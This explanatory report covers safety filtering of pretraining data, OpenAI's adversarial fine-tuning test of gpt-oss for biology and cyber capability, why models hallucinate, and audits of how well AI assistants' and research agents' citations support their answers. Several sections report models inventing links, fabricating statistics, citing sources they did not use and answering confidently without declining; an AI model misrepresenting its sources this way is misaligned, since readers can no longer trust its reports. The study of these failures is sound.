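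OpenAI wrote in the model card for gpt-oss that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge. It reused its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. The card does not give the amount of text removed or compare the models with unfiltered ones.

The company did run a different and demanding test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Its researchers took the role of a well-equipped attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

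Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Such a test is more useful than a filtering score for deciding whether to release a model, because it measures what an attacker might end up with. But it does not show whether the filter helped. A model may stay below a risk threshold because its data was filtered or because it was not very capable to begin with, and web browsing could have supplied facts that the filter had removed. Moonshot's comparison isolates the effect of the cuts but does not measure how easily someone could reverse them.

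Other large developers have often described their filters only in general terms:

- **Anthropic** mentioned "deduplication and classification" in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), without specifying what the classifiers looked for. Its published experiment on weapons data is far more detailed but used small research models.
- **Google** listed "safety filtering" in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). Its card for the open-weight Gemma 3, from the same year, was more specific and named child sexual abuse material and certain personal information.
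- **Meta** explained in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it had excluded websites likely to contain unsafe content or large amounts of personal information, as well as known adult sites. It had filtered Llama 2 more lightly in 2023, partly so that the model could help detect hate speech and partly to avoid erasing some groups of people from the data.

Reflection AI, an American company, focuses more on behaviour in its account of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The abstract of the *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes the 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data as diverse, curated and high-quality. Its safety figures measure how Beam tends to respond rather than what it knows. The abstract reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

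#### The missing details

Judging one of these filters requires knowing what it was meant to remove, how much it removed and how the developer checked the result. Most of the disclosures are vague about what the filter was meant to remove and omit the rest. "Safety filtering", for example, could mean anything from a blocklist of adult websites to a classifier trained on virology papers. Moonshot is unusual in giving a comparison, but it has not published how much data it removed.

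Developers have some good reasons to withhold details of their filtering. A detailed list of removed documents could guide someone to dangerous literature, and an unfiltered copy of a very large model would be extremely expensive to train. Developers could still publish the share of text they removed, the filter's precision on a sample, or results from a pair of smaller models, one filtered and one not. They could also reduce the cost by using the same pretraining for two versions of a model, as Moonshot did.

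### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of how they cleaned and filtered their data and detected unsuitable sources. They must give it to the AI Office on request but do not have to publish it. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

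The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, lists filtering training data as one example of a safeguard, along with monitoring and refusal training. Signatories must choose safeguards that are robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning, for the way they release the model, and must describe the safeguards and their limitations to the AI Office. They can meet these commitments without filtering training data if their other safeguards are adequate. Meta declined to sign the code but is still subject to the Act.

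The Act also requires every provider, including providers of open-source models, to publish a separate summary of its training content. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, requires a general description of how the provider avoided or removed illegal content, for example with blocklists or classifiers, but not details that would reveal trade secrets. Research papers on viruses and technical accounts of software flaws are mostly legal, so a provider could complete this part of the template without mentioning whether it had removed any.

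## How does a system tie its answers to sources?

When a user asks what dose of a drug their elderly mother should take, the danger is that the system will confidently give a false answer. Filtering the training data does little to prevent this.

### Why models state falsehoods fluently

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model from DeepSeek for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

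Their explanation begins with pretraining. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training data, so models learn it well. Birthdays follow no pattern, and a model can only memorise them one by one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, approximately:

rate of false statements when generating text ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting true statements from false ones

In the sorting task, half the statements are true and half are plausible errors, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a high enough probability. Where the data have no pattern, the model sorts badly, so it must also generate falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document it learned from was accurate.

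An assistant could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most of the tests developers compete on discourage that. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a developer who trains for high scores trains the model to guess. Like birthdays, some facts about medicines probably appear in very few documents. One example may be the right dose for an unusual combination of illnesses.

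When a system must link its claims to sources, it fetches a document that contains the needed information, such as a dose, so the model can copy the figure instead of recalling it. A reader or a program can then check the claim against the document and catch any mismatch. If no document supports the claim, the system can withhold it.

### Before or after the answer

In the most common design, software sends the question to a search engine, adds the best passages to the model's prompt with a number on each, and instructs the model to answer from them and cite the numbers. In another design, the model answers from memory, and a program then searches for a passage to attach to each sentence.

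*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using an early version of ChatGPT. In the table, "supported" is the share of sentences whose citations fully support them, and "correct" is the share of expected points the answers contained.

| Questions | Order | Supported | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions | Retrieve first | 73.6% | 40.4% |
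| Ambiguous factual questions | Write first | 26.7% | 38.3% |
| Requests for an explanation | Retrieve first | 51.1% | 12.0% |
| Requests for an explanation | Write first | 15.5% | 18.6% |

When the model wrote its answer before looking for sources, the answer was about as correct as when it retrieved first, or more so, but the sources supported it much less well. Gao and colleagues read some of the answers and found that irrelevant passages easily distracted the model when it retrieved first. When it wrote first, many of its sentences were correct but resembled none of the passages, so the program attached the closest match, which often did not support the sentence.

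Two further designs check answers against their sources. In one, the model must quote its source word for word, and software confirms that the quotation appears in the source. The other compares each claim in the finished answer with its source, then deletes or flags claims the source does not support.

An instruction to cite is only a request, because the model can still add a sentence of its own or put the wrong number after a claim. Software can enforce part of the requirement whatever the model does:

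| Design | What software can guarantee | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, then write with links | Every link leads to a retrieved document | Whether the model used the document and cited it correctly |
| Write, then search for support | Every sentence has a link | Whether the document supports the sentence |
| Quote word for word | The quotation is genuine | Whether it supports the claim |
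| Check, then delete or flag | No claim that fails the check appears unmarked | Whether the check is accurate |

### WebGPT, LaMDA and GopherCite

Three research systems tried out most of these ideas within about four months. The earliest was OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a version of GPT-3 trained to use a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, the current page and a summary of its progress, then issued a command such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. The software saved a quotation only if the exact text was on the page. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the saved quotations, and if there were none it did not answer. These rules guaranteed that each answer had at least one genuine quotation to draw on, but they did not tie every sentence to a quotation.

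WebGPT's references were mainly meant to help the people who graded its answers during training. Judging whether a technical claim is true can take an expert. It is easier to judge whether a passage supports the claim, and graders agree on that more often. Graders preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time when comparing them with answers written by people using the same browser. But Nakano and colleagues warned that this training rewards a model for choosing references that graders find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. WebGPT also sometimes relied on poor sources. For example, its answer to a question about dreams and wishes was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

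*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google model of the same name that drafted a reply before it searched. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its draft included the claim that she had inspired Miró, although her first solo exhibitions came after his main period of activity. Its searches found no evidence for this, so the model replaced the claim with a remark about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement and included a link. It had learned to do this from crowdworkers who researched its claims and corrected its replies.

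This resembles the design that checks a draft and deletes unsupported claims, except that the same model wrote the draft, chose the searches and decided when to stop. Nothing prevented it from keeping an unsupported claim. In tests, known sources could support 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims, and 65% of the replies that needed a link included one.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that wrote a claim, the title of a document and a quotation in a fixed format. While the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only words that continued a passage in the retrieved document. Without this constraint, an early version copied its quotations exactly about 75% of the time.

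#### The option to decline

In tests, GopherCite generated up to 64 candidate answers to each question. A second model, trained on people's preferences between answers, scored the candidates, and the system showed the highest-scoring one. If that score was below a set threshold, the system replaced the answer with "I don't know".

When the system answered every factual question, human raters found 80% of the answers both plausible and supported. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, that share rose to about 90% for the rest. Declining also raised the share for requests for an explanation, from 67% to about 80%. The tests used only 115 factual questions and 121 requests for an explanation, so the 80% and 67% measured before declining could be off by about six or seven points.

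When the system declines to answer some questions, it withholds good answers as well as bad ones. Suppose it would give 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it answered all of 100 factual questions. If it answered only 70, and 90% of those answers were good, it would give 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. It would have withheld 13 bad answers and 17 good ones. A charity might accept that trade-off for questions about drug doses, but probably not for questions about which foods contain iron.

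The scoring model also received only the quotation, so it could not tell when the rest of the document qualified it. If a guideline gives the usual dose in one sentence and halves it for kidney disease in the next, a quotation of the first sentence would look like good support.

Even well-supported answers could be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% true and informative. Some true claims are also hard to support with one quotation. For example, showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require evidence of every president's occupations.

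### Search assistants and research agents today

Current assistants usually retrieve sources before answering, but the model decides whether to search at all. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, using conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a model from each company. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

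The standing instructions that a company gives its model explain part of the difference in how often models search. OpenAI's o4-mini ran a search on 634 prompts under its own instructions and on 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. Even 478 is more than three times the number for GPT-5.3-chat, so the choice of model matters more than the instructions. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, questions about health led to a search less often than questions about travel. A charity that wants a source for every medical claim should therefore have its software start the search instead of leaving the decision to the model.

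When a model decides to search, it turns the user's message into short queries, often several, and may refine them after reading the results. For each prompt that led to a search, ChatGPT retrieved about 43 pages and cited about four. About 5% of its links led to pages outside its search results. None of DeepSeek's links did. Software that blocks such links would explain this, but a model could also avoid them without it.

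A finished answer usually mixes claims that match a cited page, claims that match a page the model retrieved but did not cite, and claims that match no retrieved page. The last group makes up at least 15% of claims. In ChatGPT's answers, an AI judge rated these unmatched claims 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy on average, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the link beside them. This is some evidence that deleting unsupported claims would make answers more accurate, but deleting them would also remove some true claims.

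#### Passing claims along a chain

Research agents, which write long reports with references, divide the work among several models. In a typical system, one model extracts or summarises material from web pages, another combines it into notes with citations, and an orchestrator, the model that directs the others, assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone, because a claim or its citation can change each time one model passes it to another. They distinguish four kinds of error:

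- **Hallucination.** The material the model received does not support the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input.** The material supports the sentence but came without a source.
- **Uncited output.** The material had a source, and the model dropped it.
- **Insufficient citations.** The model kept some of the necessary sources and lost others.

In Nvidia's open-source AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages extracted from single documents had problems, compared with 70.8% of the sampled sentences in the notes that combined several documents. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes, and the share of sentences in the final report that were supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator, in one added line of instructions, not to use information without citations also raised the share, to 69.6%.

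Each of these averages has a standard error of three to four points, so part of the gain may be chance. Both changes also rely on the model to follow instructions. Even with its new instruction, the orchestrator left about three in ten sentences without adequate support, and only a separate check could have stopped them from reaching the reader.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually measure the quality of citations with two numbers. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define them as follows:

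citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements that need support

citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

N is the number of citations, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number that support part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together but no single one does.

Suppose the charity's assistant gives a four-sentence answer to the question about the elderly mother with kidney disease. The drug, doses and sources are invented for this example.

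| Sentence | Links | What the linked documents contain |
|---|---|---|
| The usual adult dose is 10 mg a day. | Guideline, news article | The guideline gives this dose. The article is about the manufacturer. |
| Doctors halve the dose for patients over 75 and for those with kidney disease. | Leaflet, kidney handbook | The leaflet covers age, and the handbook covers kidney disease. |
| Common painkillers are safe to take with it. | Leaflet | The leaflet warns against one of them. |
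| A blood test after a week will show whether the dose is right. | None | Nothing to check |

The documents fully support two of the four sentences, the ones about the usual dose and the halved dose, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five links count as correct, so citation precision is 60%. The guideline gives full support on its own. The leaflet and the handbook each support half of the sentence about halving the dose, and both count because full support requires both.

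Removing the link to the news article would raise precision to 75% and leave recall at 50%. Removing the last two sentences would raise recall to 100%, but it would also remove advice about a blood test that may be right and useful. The measures also give every sentence the same weight. The claim about painkillers could seriously harm the patient and the missing link for the blood test probably would not, yet each lowers recall by the same amount.

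Scores from different studies may not be comparable, because researchers disagree about which statements need support. Liu and colleagues require it for every statement about the outside world, even obvious ones such as "the Pope is Catholic". LaMDA's evaluators skipped a claim if three crowdworkers all knew it to be true.

A system can also link minor details in an answer and leave the main claim without a source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in *The Choice* is in a coma. The answer has links for the word "novel" and for the title, which was already in the question, but none for "three months". An average over all the links could make this answer look well sourced.

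### Letting software judge support

People can judge only a limited number of sentences, so researchers often use an entailment model, which predicts whether a statement follows from a passage. To measure recall, Gao and colleagues used such a model to check whether all the passages cited for a sentence supported it together. For precision, they counted a citation as irrelevant if its passage could not support the sentence alone and the other cited passages still could. In the invented answer, the news article fails this test. The leaflet passes for the sentence about halving the dose, because without it nothing supports the part about age.

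The entailment model's decisions matched those of human judges 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Some of the errors in precision occurred because the model could not recognise partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes two further problems. Several long passages together may exceed the model's input limit, so it may miss the relevant part. And if one source supports a whole sentence while another supports only half of it, the method counts the second as redundant, although a reader might well want it.

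Newer studies often use a general language model as the judge. In Hirsch and colleagues' study, the model's labels matched people's for 76% of sentences when the labels also had to identify the kind of error. Amani and colleagues report 93% agreement on the simpler question of whether a page supports a claim.

A judge's errors matter more when a system also uses that judge to choose answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each factual question and kept the one that the entailment model scored highest for citation recall. Measured by that model, recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but people who checked the same kinds of answers found a rise only from 74.7% to 79.3%. Some answers were evidently chosen because of the model's mistakes. A developer who deletes claims that fail an automatic check should therefore measure the result with a different judge, preferably a human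 one.

### Whether the answer came from the source

A citation can support a claim even if the model never used the source. A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved document that supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and helped cause the model to make it.

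If a system searches for sources only after writing an answer, those sources cannot have shaped the answer. Retrieving sources first makes it possible for citations to show what the model relied on, but does not ensure that they do. GopherCite had the documents in its prompt but wrote each claim before the quotation, and Menick and colleagues acknowledge that its quotations might not reflect why it gave an answer.

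Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. They had it answer questions with citations, then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. The phrase alone supported nothing, so a model that relied on the content of its sources should not have cited the altered document for it. They ran the questions again and counted how often the model cited that document for the phrase when the phrase reappeared in its answer.

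| Document that received the phrase | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document the model had considered relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model apparently often chose citations by matching words. It may have answered from memory, but it could also have taken the answer from one document and then cited another that contained the same phrase. The 57% is the rate at which the model cited planted text, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues tested only one model and acknowledge that adding text to a document may change how the model arrives at its answer.

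A correct claim with a supporting source may be enough when readers can check it in seconds, as with the capital of Germany. How the model found the answer matters more when the source is a long prescribing guideline that a patient's relative may be unable to interpret. An unfaithful model can also mislead readers while passing every test of citation recall and precision. For example, if it remembers an old dose and retrieves one outdated leaflet that supports it and three newer guidelines that recommend less, it can cite only the leaflet.

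Wallat and colleagues suggest another test, which they did not run. If someone changes the relevant information in a cited document, a faithful model should change its answer or draw on other evidence. The charity could alter the dose in a private copy of a guideline and ask the same question again. If the assistant still gave the old dose and cited the altered copy, its links would not show where its answers came from.

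## Do the linked sources support the answers?

A link can fail to help a reader in four ways. For example, a charity's assistant might give a warfarin dose for someone's elderly mother, who has kidney disease, and link it to a prescribing guideline.

- **The link is dead or invented.** It leads to an error page, because the guideline has moved or because the model made up the address.
- **The page is off the subject.** It opens, but it is about the company that makes the drug.
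- **The page does not support the claim.** It covers warfarin but gives a different dose, or says nothing about kidney disease.
- **The page supports the claim but is itself wrong.** It gives the same dose, which newer guidelines have since lowered.

Software can find a dead link, and a reader can quickly spot a page on the wrong subject, but someone has to read the page closely to check whether it supports the claim. Errors in the page itself are the hardest to find, because the reader needs outside knowledge to recognize them. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, notes that citations, as usually displayed, often show only that a source exists. Whether the source suits a particular patient also depends on its age, the type of study, the people studied and the institution behind it.

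Most audits measure only one or two of these failures, so their error rates range from about 1% to more than 90%.

### Audits from 2023 to 2025

Liu, Zhang and Liang published an early audit of generative search engines in 2023. Human judges found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the engines' answers. Developers have since replaced the models behind those products, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. Many later researchers adapted the audit's measures of citation recall and precision.

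Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an early version of SourceCheckup, a system from Stanford researchers for testing medical answers. It generated questions like those on medical forums, split each model's answers into statements and compared every statement with the sources given. The team tested five models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the models gave many invalid web addresses, but the fifth, which searched the web before answering, did not. In the version of the study published in 2025, the sources did not always fully support an answer, even when the links worked and the model had searched the web.

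The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested news citations in February 2025 and published the results in the *Columbia Journalism Review* as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. It gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 citations led to error pages.

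The researchers checked the answers by hand but ran each query only once. Few people ask an assistant where a passage comes from, so the 60% figure does not measure how often ordinary news answers lack support. The test better shows what the tools did when they could not find a source. ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer.

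The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger news audit with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged over 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant issues in 45% of the answers and sourcing problems in 31%. According to the EBU's press release (2025), 20% had major accuracy issues. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

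"Sourcing problem" is a broad category here. A companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC lists invented links, sources that are hard to reach, and republished articles credited to the wrong publisher. The broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to the German broadcaster DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In July 2026 the EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows.

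#### Search engines and research agents in DeepTRACE

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. Of these, 168 were about debated subjects, often with a slant, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. The other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 judged whether each listed source supported each statement in the answer.

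In three search engines (Bing's chatbot, Perplexity and You.com), between 40% and 68% of citations led to a page that supported the statement. The team also tested research agents:

| Research agent | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% |
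| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% |

More than half of Perplexity's citations were good, yet almost none of its statements had support. The second column counts only statements that help answer the question, and the judge put just 22.5% of Perplexity's statements in that group, so most of its good citations may have belonged to the rest. The judge may also have been inconsistent, since its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's verdicts on the same 100 cases. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table but 40.3% in its text. The ranking of the agents is therefore less certain than the precise figures make it look, although GPT-5's lead is large.

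### Dead and invented links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether cited pages exist. The researchers took the links that ten systems gave in answer to 100 research questions and had a program try to open each one. When a link failed, the program looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive held a copy, the page had once existed, and the researchers counted the link as stale. Otherwise they counted it as invented. The archive misses some real pages, so some links counted as invented may have been stale.

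| System | Links that failed | Invented links |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Gemini's research agent gave an average of 113 links per question, so a typical report contained about 15 invented ones. Together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Gemini's agent accounts for the entire difference, because OpenAI's invented a smaller share than six of the eight models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have limited its agent to links it had visited, but they could not check this from outside.

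For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions, every failed link was invented. A system that copies addresses from search results should occasionally return a link to a page that has since disappeared. These models returned no such links, which suggests that they sometimes wrote an address from memory.

Dead links were also more common in some subjects than others. In a second test, three newer models answered questions from specialists in 32 fields and gave 168,021 links, of which 8.2% failed. In healthcare and medicine, the failure rate was 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 4.0% for Claude in mathematics. The charity could not assume that a model whose links worked reliably in other subjects would also give reliable links in medicine.

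#### Checking links before the reader sees them

Broken links are the easiest of the four failures to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the three newer models an 83-line link checker and let them correct their answers. On 435 questions, the share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

The real rates were probably somewhat higher, because the checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the links. Often this was because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share of all the unclassified links were dead, the rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude would rise by about two percentage points.

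The model also has to act on the link checker's results. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work. Instead of relying on the model, a developer could have software delete dead links, but this would leave some claims without a source. Neither approach shows whether a working page supports the claim.

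### Working links to relevant pages

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the first three failures separately in *Cited but Not Verified*. They connected 14 models to a web search tool and had them write reports on research questions from a pool of 130. A program extracted each sentence and its links, then opened the pages. An AI judge decided whether each page covered the same subject as the sentence and whether it supported the facts stated.

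| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts. A reader who opened a few links and skimmed the pages would therefore get too favourable an impression. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored much lower than Opus 4.5, so newer models did not always do better. Three open-weight models produced a report with usable citations in only 17% to 40% of attempts.

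Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but it measures agreement with the linked page. A true claim fails if the page does not mention it, and a false claim passes if the page repeats it.

Some of the paper's rules also make the test strict. The judge considered each page alone, so two pages that each supported half a sentence would probably both fail. A link at the end of a passage was treated as the source for all the unlinked sentences before it. Models often use one link for several sentences, but this rule also penalises background remarks that the link was not meant to support. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. The paper does not specify whether the same limit applied to the check of facts. If it did, claims supported only further down a long guideline would also have failed.

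#### More searching, less support

The researchers then varied how many times two models could use their tools while writing a report. The table gives the share of facts that the linked pages supported.

| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The rate at which linked sources supported the answers fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude from the shallowest search to the deepest. At every depth, more than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages.

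Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more material to combine mixes up which fact came from which page. The claims may also have become more specific. A model that has read a hundred pages can include many more figures than one that has read two, and each figure needs an exact match in the source.

The samples seem to have been small. Claude's scores at 10, 50 and 100 tool uses are consistent with 29 of 39 citations, 30 of 49 and 27 of 46, and its starting score of 80.0% could come from as few as 4 of 5. With samples this small, much of Claude's decline could be chance. GPT-5.4's scores are consistent with larger samples, and its fall from 45.9% to 16.7% is hard to explain by chance.

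A developer could respond by limiting the number of searches. This might raise the share of supported facts but cause the model to miss the best source. The test would not detect that omission because it checks only what the report includes.

### Where research agents lose the source

Hirsch and colleagues measured how often each model in a research agent made mistakes, and traced errors in finished reports back to the model that introduced them. They first checked whether the input to the orchestrator, which assembles the report, supported the sentence containing the error, and whether the orchestrator had kept the citations. If the orchestrator had made no mistake, they repeated the check on the model that had written its input, working backward until they found a mistake or reached the original document.

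| System | Citation recall | Errors introduced by the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

The 84.7% share of errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator is surprising, because it made mistakes in only 30.9% of the sentences sampled from its own output, while the model that wrote the research notes made them more than twice as often. One explanation is that many of the notes never reached the report. The tracing method also works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if both models mishandled the same sentence, it would count only the orchestrator's mistake. After Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information, its share of the remaining errors fell to 77%, and the note-writer's rose from about 15% to 23%. Fixing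 the orchestrator alone would probably reveal more of the note-writer's mistakes.

The systems failed in different ways. MS-Agent sometimes cited the number of an internal note that readers could not open. TrajectoryKit, which runs on the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, repeatedly made up statistics and cited sources that did not contain them. Its citations supported only 7% of the sentences that needed them, yet it scored about as well as MS-Agent on a common test of report quality. A developer who chose a system by that test would not notice the problem.

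In AI-Q, about 70% of the errors were missing or incomplete citations. In these cases, the system had material that supported what it wrote, but the reader could not trace the sentence to that material.

#### Support in pages that the answer does not cite

Amani and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary assistants, in the donated conversations and in their own tests. For each claim in an answer, an AI judge looked for support in the page linked beside it, then in the other cited pages, and finally in pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited.

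The link next to a claim supported it 30% to 46% of the time. For 14% to 53% of claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the only support came from retrieved pages that the answer did not cite.

Readers can't tell from an answer alone whether the model took an uncited claim from a source or made it up. In ChatGPT's answers, claims from uncited pages scored 3.33 out of 5 for accuracy, close to claims with an adjacent link and well above claims with no support. A developer could recover many of the uncited claims by searching the retrieved pages again and adding the missing links. Deleting every uncited claim would remove these along with the made-up ones.

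Invented links were rare, at 1% to 2%, although Amani and colleagues sorted links the same way Rao and colleagues did. Most of the answers came from everyday conversations and had only a few links. The models in the controlled tests were also newer. Comparisons between companies need some care because the researchers used each company's own model as its judge, to keep donated conversations from passing between companies.

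### Why the figures differ so much

Definitions alone can change a score greatly. The invented four-sentence answer about a drug dose, used earlier to illustrate citation recall and precision, had five links. Its guideline supported one sentence, and a leaflet and a handbook each supported half of another. If all the links work, and a judge treats each sentence as one statement, the same answer gets these results:

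| What the audit counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Links that work | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Links that help to support their sentence (Liu and colleagues' citation precision) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Sentences with full support from their links together (citation recall) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Links that support the whole sentence alone (close to the strict rule in *DeepTRACE* and *Cited but Not Verified*) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
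| Answers without a significant problem (similar to the EBU's measure) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

Scores for whole answers are especially hard to compare with scores for sentences. If 5% of sentences had a serious problem, and the problems were independent, about 40% of ten-sentence answers would contain at least one. The systems behind the EBU's 45% figure could therefore be right in most of what they write.

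Some audits check whether a reference's details are correct, but not whether the source supports the answer. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test based on orthopaedic guidelines, 49.34% of references had completely correct details, such as title and authors. The test counted typing errors and made-up papers equally as failures, and counted a fully correct reference to an irrelevant study as a success.

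Results also depend on the questions asked. The Tow Center's task required one exact article, while a general health question may have hundreds of suitable pages. Long research tasks and loaded political questions probably produce more unsupported claims than everyday requests, but no audit has tested the same systems on all these kinds of question under the same rules.

Journalists who know a story well can recognise missing context that a program comparing sentences with pages may overlook. But the broadcasters had an interest in the outcome, since they were asking for more control over how AI companies use their work. AI judges can check far more claims, but how often they agree with people varies. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their AI judge's decisions by hand but did not publish an agreement rate.

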